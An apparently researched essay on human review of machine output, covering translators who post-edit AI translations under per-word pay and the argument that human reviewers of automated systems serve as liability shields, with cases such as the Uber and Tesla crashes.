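A model that reliably fixed the errors people overlook would be especially useful. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) found that models and human editors revise different passages. Six language models edited human translations into 54 languages and regional varieties. They tended to leave literal wording alone and revise idiomatic phrases, while human editors did the opposite. Only one of the six models improved on the human drafts, as measured by an automatic quality score. Human drafts have different faults from machine output, so the models might do better at correcting machine translations. But a model that rewrites good idiomatic phrases gives the human editor more to check.

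### AI translations on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers restricted a number of contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the translations had added false information, according to a 404 Media report quoted by OSNews. This is good evidence that errors got into articles despite the involvement of paid contributors, but it doesn't establish how common the errors were or how many others the contributors had caught before publishing.

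Some readers of OSNews objected that volunteers could never translate most of Wikipedia by hand, so the alternative to an imperfect article is often no article. They argued that other people can correct the article later, and that fixing an error is easier than writing an article from scratch. This argument is reasonable for errors that a later reader will notice, but much weaker for a fluent false statement, because someone who knows only the language of the translation can't compare it with the original. Another reader suggested leaving unchecked machine translation to the people who want it. They can run the original article through a tool such as Google Translate, and will then know that nobody has checked the result.

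## Under what conditions do post-editors work?

Yamada's students had a week to correct 486 words at home. Professional post-editors usually have a deadline and earn a fixed amount per word, so extra checking lowers their hourly income.

### How agencies buy post-editing

A business that needs a translation often hires an agency, which passes the work to a freelancer. Girletti and Lefer's *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (2025) covered 176 freelance language professionals in Belgium in the summer of 2024. Of the 70 who described their post-editing work, 80% did it for agencies and 16% for direct clients.

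Agencies usually pay for post-editing by the word, at less than the translation rate. For English into French, they paid the Belgian freelancers an average of €0.09 per word for translation and €0.05 for post-editing, 44% less. Each average comes from only 12 people. In a survey by the agency GTS Translation, translators who offered a discount for post-editing most often gave 10% to 30%, though some gave up to 50%. Agencies often cut the rate further for sentences that resemble ones in the translation memory. The Belgian freelancers reported discounts linked to their translation software in 80% of their post-editing arrangements with agencies.

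When Girletti and Lefer asked these freelancers for the best way to price post-editing, 59 of 81 chose an hourly rate, but only 9 of the 79 arrangements with agencies used one. The choice matters most when the machine's draft is bad, because post-editors paid by the word get nothing for the extra work, which the agency would pay for under an hourly rate.

Buyers may also expect a certain daily output. *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?* (Koponen, 2016) cites an estimate that post-editing raises a professional's output from 2,000 to 3,500 words a day, and a commonly quoted figure of 5,000. At 5,000 words in an eight-hour day, a post-editor has just under two minutes for a 20-word sentence, compared with almost five minutes at 2,000. These estimates predate neural translation, and the highest one also assumed experienced post-editors, a system built for the subject and possibly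 a source text already simplified for the machine.

### What a rate cut does to the time per sentence

Suppose a freelancer wants to earn H euros an hour, the rate is r euros per word, and sentences average w words. The number of seconds available for each sentence is

T = 3600·w·r/H

The table assumes 20-word sentences and a target of €36 an hour before tax. The target is invented, but €0.09 and €0.05 are the Belgian averages for English into French.

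| Rate per word | Words per hour needed to earn €36 | Seconds per sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €0.09 (translation) | 400 | 180 |
| €0.063 (30% discount) | 571 | 126 |
| €0.05 (Belgian post-editing rate) | 720 | 100 |
| €0.045 (50% discount) | 800 | 90 |

The time per sentence falls by the same percentage as the rate, whatever the target income. At €0.05, the 100 seconds have to cover reading both versions, looking up terms and typing corrections, as well as unpaid tasks such as reading the agency's instructions. That may be plenty for an easy sentence, but a term that takes five minutes to look up uses up the time for three sentences.

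At 720 words an hour, a text as long as the one in the Zagreb experiment would take 21 minutes. The students in that experiment had found 60% of the errors after about that long and were still finding more. Professionals may find errors faster, so this is only a rough guide to how many errors post-editors miss for lack of time.

A post-editor can ignore the target and keep spending 180 seconds on each sentence, but will then earn €20 an hour. A lower rate therefore reduces income, checking time or both, unless the machine's draft saves enough work. With a discount of d, post-editing must go 1/(1−d) times as fast as translation to keep hourly income the same. A 30% discount requires a speed gain of 43%, and a 50% discount requires 100%.

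For the Belgian rates, the required gain is 80%. But Girletti and Lefer rounded the averages to the nearest cent, so the true figure could be between about 55% and 110%.

### Is post-editing faster than translating?

The largest study of speed, *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023), analysed records of real work from the agency TranslateMedia. The records cover about 66 million translated words and 24 million post-edited words in 11 language pairs, from January 2019 to June 2021. The 879 freelancers involved worked as translators, post-editors or revisers.

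Post-editing was 66% faster than translation on average, but results ranged from 130% faster for English into French to 7% slower for English into Swedish. Smaller studies that Koponen and Terribile cite also found large differences. The next table shows how each result would affect hourly income if post-editing paid €0.05 per word and translation paid €0.09. These weren't the actual rates in the studies.

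| Work | Change in speed with post-editing | Change in hourly income at these rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TranslateMedia, English into French | +130% | +28% |
| The software company Autodesk, four languages | +74% | −3% |
| TranslateMedia, all language pairs | +66% | −8% |
| Banking and finance, German into French | +60% | −11% |
| A novel | +36% | −24% |
| Banking and finance, German into Italian | +9% | −39% |
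| TranslateMedia, English into Swedish | −7% | −48% |

At a 30% discount, income would rise in all of the first four rows. Applying a single discount to every job can therefore raise income for work in one language and severely cut it in another, even when the subject is the same.

An average can also mislead within a single language. Post-editing from English into Polish looked 18% faster than translation, but 4% slower once Terribile excluded unusually fast jobs. At least one of the excluded records was almost certainly wrong, since it implied that someone had read both texts and corrected the translation at 9,721 words an hour. Others may have been genuine. But the remaining 89% of Polish post-editing jobs averaged 520 words an hour, so an agency that set its discount from the overall average would have underpaid for most of the work.

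Speed also varied from person to person, and post-editors' average speeds were more spread out than translators'. Across all languages, the middle half of post-editing jobs ran from 530 to 1,440 words an hour, or 136 to 50 seconds for a 20-word sentence. A translator in Wales told Cambrian News that correcting AI translations paid significantly less than translating, although she sometimes had to rewrite the whole text, which took longer than starting from scratch.

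The comparison probably makes post-editing look better than it is, because TranslateMedia tended to send well-structured, repetitive texts for post-editing, and those may be easier to translate by any method. The recorded times also exclude keyboard pauses of more than two minutes, so they miss much of the time people spent on research or reading instructions. A freelancer's real hourly income would be lower than these speeds suggest.

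At TranslateMedia, a second linguist revised every text, and revisers worked 38% faster on post-edited texts than on human translations. In the middle half of these post-editing jobs, revisers spent 13 to 36 seconds per 20-word sentence. The agency paid revisers the same for both kinds of text and asked for the same quality. Terribile suggests that the post-edited texts may have been better, or that revisers took them less seriously. If revisers took less care, the second check was weaker on machine-drafted texts. Many buyers may get no second check at all, because the international standards, she notes, treat revision as a key step for human translation but not for post-editing.

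Some agencies base pay on edit distance, a measure of how many characters the post-editor changed. Terribile found only a weak connection between the amount of editing and the time it took when she counted all the editing in a job. If we pick two of the jobs at random, the one with more editing was slower about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no connection. Edit distance also doesn't account for the time spent carefully reading a sentence that turns out to be right. Post-editors who earn more for changing text have a reason to make unnecessary edits and little reason to spend time on a fluent sentence that might contain an error.

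### What translators say about the work

In January 2026, the European Council of Literary Translators' Associations (CEATL) surveyed 1,785 literary translators. Patron (2026), an official of an Italian association of AI professionals, reports some of the results in an opinion piece for the French book-trade magazine ActuaLitté. About 580 of the translators (32.5%) had received offers of post-editing work, and about 390 of those (67.3%) had refused. CEATL pointed to tighter deadlines, worse rates and little recognition for the translator's contribution.

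Offers of post-editing work appear to have become much more common. In a 2023 survey by CEATL (2024), only 152 of 1,497 literary translators (10%) said a client had ever asked them to post-edit a literary translation. But both groups were volunteers, and people worried about AI may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about it. The wording may also have influenced answers. In one survey invitation, CEATL put "post-editing" in quotation marks and said that "reworking" or "adaptation" would describe the job better.

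Nearly half of the respondents in 2026 didn't get their main income from literary translation, which probably made it easier to refuse. Freelancers who depend on agencies have less choice. In Belgium, 21% of those who post-edited for agencies were satisfied with their income from it, compared with 33% for translating through agencies and 67% for translating for direct clients. Some described agency translation work as a "race to the bottom" with little room to negotiate. But 64% of the respondents were satisfied with their careers overall, so the low satisfaction with agency income doesn't simply reflect general unhappiness. Girletti and Lefer recruited the Belgian respondents through the national translators' association and their own social media, so they may have missed people with weaker ties to the profession.

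Translators elsewhere report similar pressures. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) invited about 2,750 members of Quebec's professional association to take a survey in late 2025, and 175 completed it. More respondents agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting towards post-editing. Bowker and Rodrigues also describe a British survey by Sakamoto and colleagues (2025), in which post-editing made up 23.5% of respondents' work on average. Respondents who did more post-editing tended to think their pay was less fair. Post-editing may have caused this dissatisfaction, or translators with little bargaining power may get both more post-editing and worse pay.

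The European Language Industry Survey covers agencies and buyers as well as freelancers. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* reports that the survey's figures for the use of machine translation in professional translation rose from more than 30% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and above 50% in 2025. *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), a presentation by Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), quotes the survey's 2026 report, which describes language professionals as moving gradually from "pure production" to a wider range of services, at different speeds in different parts of the market. The survey is an open call, so its respondents are also volunteers, and changes from one year to the next may partly reflect who chose to answer.

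Press reports can make small samples seem much larger. Cambrian News wrote that the Society of Authors had surveyed its 12,500 members and that over a third of the translators had already lost work to AI. According to Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation*, only 78 translators answered, so "over a third" means about 28 people.

### Who decides how the work is done

Post-editors can change any word of a machine translation but often have no say in the conditions that determine how many errors they catch. At TranslateMedia, project and account managers agreed with clients which texts to translate and which to post-edit. AVTE, a European federation of audiovisual translators' associations, complains in a manifesto on machine translation that project managers with no training or experience in translation often make this decision. It says they sometimes also tell translators to keep as much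 of the machine's draft as possible. Translators given that instruction need a stronger reason to correct anything.

AVTE also describes how subtitling companies split a job that one specialist used to do. One person now makes a template with the timings, another proofreads it, a third translates, and a fourth proofreads the translation. Each earns considerably less because each supposedly does less work, and post-editing divides the job further. Splitting up the work can also hide errors, because the meaning of a line in a film may depend on the speaker's tone or on what is happening on screen. A post-editor who sees only the written lines may not notice that a translation is wrong for the scene.

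The chain between the buyer and the post-editor can be longer still. When CEATL (2024) surveyed its member associations, one reported a subcontractor that sold ready-to-publish books translated by AI and post-edited. A publisher that buys such a book may never deal with the person who checked it, or know how long the check took.

According to AVTE, low rates push post-editors towards a "this will do" approach, in which they accept barely passable sentences so they can work fast enough to earn a decent wage. Revisers then have more to fix for the same pay. We would expect this from the arithmetic of low rates, but AVTE's manifesto is advocacy and doesn't measure quality at different rates. AVTE also warns that experienced translators are leaving and that students, amateurs and part-timers are replacing them. If so, post-editors could catch a smaller share of errors even if deadlines stay the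 same, because novices corrected fewer errors than experienced translators in the experiments.

### The case for an "expert in the lead"

Many translators object to the role itself as well as to the pay. *When results matter* (Robertson, 2026), an article for Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting, contrasts the human in the loop with what the translator Michael Bailey calls an "expert in the lead". This expert decides whether, when and how to use a machine, and takes responsibility for the final text.

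Meeting AVTE's demands would put much of this into practice. It wants translators to be able to hide the machine's suggestions or see only those above a chosen quality level. It also wants translators to help design the tools, and companies to set pay and expected output at levels that allow careful work.

The speed records give this proposal some support, because the benefit of a machine draft varies so much between texts and people that a fixed rule will often be wrong. The person doing the work is well placed to notice when a draft is slowing them down. Translating a difficult passage from scratch also prevents an expert from being misled by a plausible machine mistranslation.

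But translators don't always know which tools help them catch errors. Most editors in Sarti and colleagues' experiment thought the highlights hadn't helped them, although the groups with highlights corrected more of the planted errors. Robertson doesn't test whether experts in the lead make fewer mistakes than ordinary post-editors with the same time and pay. Her institute represents professional translators, and the article recommends its directory to buyers. An expert who can choose their tools but still gets €0.05 per word will have the same 100 seconds per sentence.

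### The case for cheaper review

The lower price of post-editing lets buyers with limited budgets translate texts that would otherwise stay in one language. At the Belgian rates, €900 pays a freelancer to translate 10,000 words from scratch, or to translate 2,500 words of safety instructions from scratch and post-edit 13,500 words of less important text. The second option gives the buyer 60% more text, and a professional still translates the safety instructions, where a mistake could hurt someone.

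Translators' representatives accept part of this argument. Robertson acknowledges that technology has made translation available to more people. AVTE says that using machine translation for easier projects could help the industry meet growing demand, and that light post-editing may suit internal messages or media monitoring. Many readers also seem willing to accept AI translation. Patron cites a poll by the German industry group Bitkom in which 79% of 1,006 people approved of using AI to translate books, although 72% wanted publishers to label any use of AI in a book.

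Post-edited texts aren't necessarily worse than human translations. In the Autodesk study, the company's quality team judged every text fit for publication and marked more sentences for correction in the human translations than in the post-edited ones. Koponen concludes in a review that post-editing can produce texts of similar quality to human translations, though evaluators in one experiment rated the style of post-edited texts lower. These results come from older translation systems and mostly from controlled studies.

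Matching the level of review to the risk works only if somebody can recognise the risky passages. A project manager may treat a brochure as marketing and overlook a line about allergies that a translator would probably notice. The argument also depends on whether the lower price still covers the time needed for checking. A lower rate can leave that time untouched if a good draft halves the typing. But if the draft saves little, the discount reduces either the post-editor's income or the time for checking, and the buyer won't see which.

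### Do lower rates lead to more missed errors?

Researchers have measured catch rates, speed and pay, but few have tested whether lower pay or a shorter deadline makes post-editors miss more errors. Speed alone is not enough to tell, because a fast post-editor may be skilled, careless or working on an easy text. The surveys show that many translators are unhappy with their rates, but not how that affects their corrections. Some may skip checks to protect their income, while others may check just as carefully and earn less.

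A direct test would give comparable professionals the same texts with the same planted errors, and assign per-word rates and deadlines at random. Paying some of them by the hour instead would show whether they use the extra time to find errors or to make stylistic changes.

Agencies may already have enough data for a rougher answer. TranslateMedia recorded how fast each post-editing job went and how much the reviser then changed, but Terribile didn't compare the two. If revisers changed more in the jobs that a post-editor finished faster than they usually worked, after allowing for the type of text, that would suggest that haste reduced accuracy. This comparison would miss errors that the reviser also overlooked, and revisers who have 13 seconds for a sentence are likely to overlook some.

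## Does a human reviewer shield the organisation from blame?

A post-editor who has 100 seconds to check a sentence may still have to answer for any mistake left in it. Doctors, police officers and drivers who oversee machines can be in the same position. Some critics argue that such a reviewer is mainly a liability shield, protecting the organisation from legal or public responsibility whether or not they catch errors.

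The argument has four steps:

1. An organisation hands control of a task to a system, so the system's design determines most outcomes.
2. Formal responsibility stays with a person, who has the final word under the law, a contract or the system's instructions.
3. When something goes wrong, managers, reporters or investigators put it down to that person's mistake.
4. The organisation pays less for the failure, so it has less reason to fix the system.

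Shifting blame to a reviewer can make a system less safe by weakening the organisation's financial reason to repair faults. Suppose a fault will cause $1 million of harm and would cost $500,000 to repair. An organisation that has to pay for all the harm saves money by repairing the fault. If the reviewer takes so much of the blame that the organisation pays for only a third of the harm, about $333,000, it saves money by leaving the fault alone.

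### Pilots as a crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the idea to people who take the blame for a system they barely controlled. The blame they absorb protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computer stopped preventing manoeuvres that could cause a stall. One of the pilots raised the nose, although the way out of a stall is to lower it. The controls gave neither pilot a physical sign of what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was at its steepest, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning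 stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators blamed a combination of factors, including the plane's feedback to the crew, training and the crew's response. American news coverage focused on the pilots. A typical CNN report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, the failure counts as the pilot's alone.

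Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, but argues that the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated planes and had little practice for this situation. She also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician entered certain commands quickly, the machine could deliver a dose while indicating that it hadn't. The press blamed the computer. Technicians couldn't have known about the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the problem to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, heavily publicised accidents. Her article is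 about public perceptions of blame, and a few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is.

### A promise that makes a flawed system acceptable

Human oversight can also shield an organisation from scrutiny before anything goes wrong. Green argues that a promise of oversight makes officials and the public accept systems they would otherwise question. If reviewers can't provide the promised oversight, flawed systems come into use with a false assurance of safety.

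Green's main example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their own discretion. The court required a list of concerns about the tool to accompany the scores. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. He argues that there is no reason to use the scores if they may not change any sentence, and that if they may, the court should have asked whether they were accurate enough.

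Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics objected, the service called the algorithm a "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency that uses both descriptions can credit the algorithm for good results and blame staff for bad ones.

In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the way officers had investigated. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have been more careful, as Green accepts, but their superiors had chosen to use a system with that error rate. The city still paid $300,000 to settle the man's lawsuit in 2024.

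Elish's and Green's arguments don't depend on anyone deceiving the public. Elish says that operators may become crumple zones "accidentally or intentionally", and a legislator who requires human oversight may sincerely expect it to work. Green infers the effect from what courts, agencies and vendors said, and doesn't test whether they would have rejected the systems if no human had been involved. The promise of oversight is also sometimes partly true, since Allegheny County's call workers made up for some of their tool's errors. Reviewers don't always protect the people in charge, either. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal even though staff had checked the model's selections by hand.

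### The Uber test driver

The fatal Uber crash of 2018 comes closer to the pattern, because prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found fault with both in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

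Uber's software couldn't predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. Whenever it reclassified the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second, partly to let the driver take over. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its drivers had occasionally encountered people crossing in the middle of a road.

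Vasquez streamed a video on her phone for the whole trip and spent nearly a third of it looking down. On an earlier pass of the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react in time to prevent the crash. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against inattention. The NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber should have expected it.

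Vasquez therefore had real control over the outcome and failed to use it, which makes her a less sympathetic example than the term "moral crumple zone" suggests. But the criminal case dealt with only part of what went wrong. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor, Sheila Polk, wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", without giving reasons (Polk, 2019). Her office had taken the case because the local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, and she sent it back to them to consider charges. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the court gave her three years of supervised probation (*Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, BusinessLIVE, 2023).

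Uber still faced some consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB's chairman publicly described the crash as the last link in "a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that hadn't put safety first (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver*, 2019).

Uber also repaired much of what had failed, contrary to the last step of the argument. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's automatic braking on. It changed its own software to account for people crossing anywhere, to keep track of an object's earlier positions and to brake even when that could only make a collision less severe. The publicity and the settlement probably gave Uber enough reason to do this without a criminal charge. An error that harms people one at a time, without attracting reporters or investigators, might not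 lead to repairs.

### The verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

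Tesla called McGee "solely at fault", because he had been speeding, looking for his phone and pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot (Straight Arrow News, *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*). The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. They also said the name "Autopilot" misled people about what the system could do.

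In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It made Tesla liable for $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

If the $42.6 million is Tesla's 33% share, the total compensation was about $129 million. McGee's share of the blame would then have saved Tesla about $86 million, but punitive damages raised what Tesla owes to nearly twice the total compensation. By the earlier calculation, a company that expected such verdicts would have a strong reason to fix its system even if juries mostly blamed drivers.

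But this case was unusual because the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. In most American states, people who are mainly to blame for an accident can't collect compensation from anyone else involved. The table shows what Tesla would owe for a $10 million loss if a jury split the fault in the same way and awarded no punitive damages.

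| Injured person | Rule on shared fault | Tesla pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bystander who did nothing wrong | Each party pays its own share | $3.3 million |
| The Tesla's driver | The driver's share of the fault reduces the compensation | $3.3 million |
| The Tesla's driver | A person mainly at fault gets nothing | Nothing |

Under the last rule, the driver's mistake frees the company from all liability, even though the jury has found that its product contributed to the crash.

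Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In September the plaintiffs told the appeals court that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car wasn't defective (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

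Two outside groups, both with a financial interest in the outcome, have used the appeal to argue about incentives. A manufacturers' association told the court that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

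The Uber and Tesla results are compatible because a prosecutor has to prove a crime, while a civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage. Uber settled, so no jury decided how much of Herzberg's death was the company's fault.

### How people divide blame in experiments

Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 on how people assign blame when a human and a machine share control of a car. Participants read about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. One driver had main control and another could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

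This supports the third step of the argument in cases like Uber's, where the software and the driver both failed. It also suggests that adding a careless reviewer could reduce the blame people place on a faulty machine. But people who read a short story don't know about disabled brakes or ignored warnings. The Benavides jury heard detailed evidence about Tesla's design. It also gave most of the blame to the driver, but still imposed $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

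In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to imagine a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the problem than if the AI had missed it too. When the AI had also missed it, the radiologist got no clear benefit compared with having used no AI. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when told how often the AI made mistakes, at least in the brain bleed case.

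A reviewer who knows this has a reason to defer to the system. In the earlier example, both kinds of mistake were equally bad for the reviewer, who overrode the system whenever an error was more likely than not. If juries' reactions make overriding a correct output twice as bad for the reviewer as accepting a wrong one, the reviewer overrides only when the probability of an error is above 67%. Fear of blame could lead to more unnecessary scans and more wrong suggestions being accepted.

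The experiment shows that an AI can increase the blame on a radiologist. Participants judged only the radiologist, so the experiment doesn't show whether this reduces the blame on the hospital or the software company.

### Doctors who answer for the software

Tom Lawton and colleagues warned in 2024 that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI. They were concerned about a common arrangement in which software recommends a treatment and a clinician accepts or rejects it. The clinician may understand little about how the software reached its recommendation but remains legally accountable for the decision. Lawton and colleagues add that the arrangement reduces the clinician to a check on the software and leaves less room for discussing what the patient wants.

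Some errors are especially hard for a doctor to catch. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of software that finds tumours from patterns in an image that people can't see, so the doctor can't tell whether the software is right by looking at the image again. Htin also describes how social workers who use predictive tools are blamed for ignoring the data if they override a score and a child comes to harm, and for discrimination if they follow a biased score.

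In England, public hospitals normally cover negligence claims against their staff through a shared indemnity scheme, so a doctor who is held accountable doesn't necessarily pay the compensation. The doctor may still face an internal investigation, a professional regulator and years of stress. A doctor in private practice may depend on their own insurance. The term "liability sink" therefore covers several burdens, and an employer can relieve doctors of the financial one without giving them more control over the software.

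### Translators who certify machine output

Legal translators can have even less protection, because many are freelancers. Panezi and O'Shea (2023), in *How can we manage the risks and liabilities associated with legal translation*, distinguish translators who choose to use machine translation from those who must correct or certify a machine draft that somebody else ordered. Translators who choose the tool can judge whether it suits the text, and they usually bear the risk of that choice. Those who are handed a draft can do little about the tool except refuse the job. Panezi and O'Shea argue that the law should treat the two situations differently.

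The difference is more serious when a translator certifies a document, because the translator is formally vouching for its accuracy and a court or immigration office may rely on that statement. Panezi and O'Shea say that omissions are common in machine translations of legal texts. The translation alone doesn't show that a clause is missing, so the translator has to compare the whole draft with the original before certifying it.

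Contracts can shift even more of the risk to freelancers through indemnity clauses, in which a freelancer promises to cover an agency's losses if a client claims compensation for a mistake. The company that supplies the translation software often accepts no such risk. Google, for example, disclaims any warranty of accuracy in the standard notice for its translations. Professional indemnity insurance can pay for a freelancer's mistakes, but only up to a limit, and many policies exclude liability that the freelancer would not have without the contract. A translator therefore has to check that the policy covers both post-editing and the promises in the agency's contract.

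Suppose an agency needs a 2,000-word contract in another language. At the Belgian rates mentioned earlier, a freelancer would earn €180 for translating it or €100 for post-editing it. If a missing clause costs the client €50,000, a freelancer who has agreed to an unlimited indemnity could owe that amount in either case, which equals the pay for about 280 such translations or 500 such post-editing jobs. If the freelancer's agreement instead limits liability to the fee, a post-editor owes €100 and the agency or client bears the rest.

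Panezi and O'Shea think machine translation is already weakening translators' power to negotiate such terms. They warn that translators could end up with more liability without the translations getting any better. Their short position paper includes no court cases or insurance claims, so it explains how translators could become liability shields but not how often they have had to pay.

### When the organisation still has to answer

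In many legal systems, employers must pay for harm that their staff negligently cause at work, so an employed reviewer gives the organisation little financial protection. A patient who can show that a hospital's radiologist was careless can usually make the hospital pay without proving that its software was defective. A hospital that blames its radiologist may even make the patient's case easier.

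This rule doesn't generally cover independent freelancers, and it doesn't make Tesla answer for a driver's carelessness, because the driver is a customer rather than an employee. It also doesn't protect employees from prosecution or dismissal. Uber could compensate Herzberg's family, but Vasquez still had to serve probation.

Carelessness by the reviewer doesn't have to excuse the organisation either. Htin relies on the Learned Hand formula, a test from American negligence law. It treats someone as negligent for leaving out a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

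B < P·L

Htin argues that an organisation should be liable if it appoints a reviewer without designing the system and training so that the person can do the job. The same logic applies to a carmaker deciding whether to install a camera that checks whether drivers are watching the road. Suppose the camera costs $500 per car and would prevent a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $1,000, which is more than the camera costs, so the manufacturer should install it. Drivers who look at their phones strengthen the case, because the camera is meant to address their inattention.

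A named reviewer can also help people harmed by a decision, because those people know whom to ask for reasons. A doctor who could lose their licence may be more willing to reject a bad recommendation. But naming a reviewer helps little if that person can't change the decision, like a motor vehicle clerk who can only repeat the rule.

Removing the reviewer could leave nobody answerable. Michigan's MIDAS system took money from people before any official had looked at their cases, so those people had no individual decision-maker to question. If nobody had been in the driver's seat of Uber's car, prosecutors who saw no basis for charging the company might have had nobody to charge. In a civil case, though, Uber would have lost the most obvious person to blame. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot and rejected the suggestion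 that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Whether anyone answers for an automated decision depends on the law as well as on whether a human took part.

### Is the shielding deliberate?

Organisations deliberately blame people after something goes wrong, as Tesla did in court and the suppliers of Detroit's facial recognition system did in public. This doesn't show that they gave a human the final decision in order to have someone to blame, since Tesla's drivers, for example, were also supposed to prevent crashes.

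Uber deliberately relied on its driver to brake, but the NTSB says it did so for a technical reason, to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. Elish describes the limits on when autopilots operate as partly a "liability shield", but that is her interpretation. Wagner also infers intent when he treats heavy personal liability as a sign that an organisation wanted someone to take the blame.

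The evidence about Cigna is stronger. Its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each review, which suggests that their signatures served mainly to meet the legal requirement for a medical review. Cigna disputes this description, and the reported documents don't show that it meant its doctors to take the blame. Rules that apply only to fully automated decisions give other organisations a similar reason to add a nominal reviewer, but this doesn't prove that they have done so.

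Proof that an organisation deliberately used reviewers as a shield would have to come from internal records, such as an email recommending human approval because it would shift liability to staff. If an organisation tested its reviewers with planted errors, found that they caught almost none and still told the public that human review made the system safe, it could no longer claim to have believed in the safeguard.

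## When does the law count a human review as real?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing, if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It then has extra duties, such as giving people meaningful information about the logic involved. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let them ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result.

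Article 22 doesn't cover decisions that are only partly automated, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year and pays reviewers €36 an hour. A two-second click on each decision costs €2,000 a year, while a five-minute check costs €300,000. If a click were enough to avoid Article 22, few lenders would pay for the check. Courts and regulators have therefore had to decide how much the human must contribute.

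### When the score already decides the case

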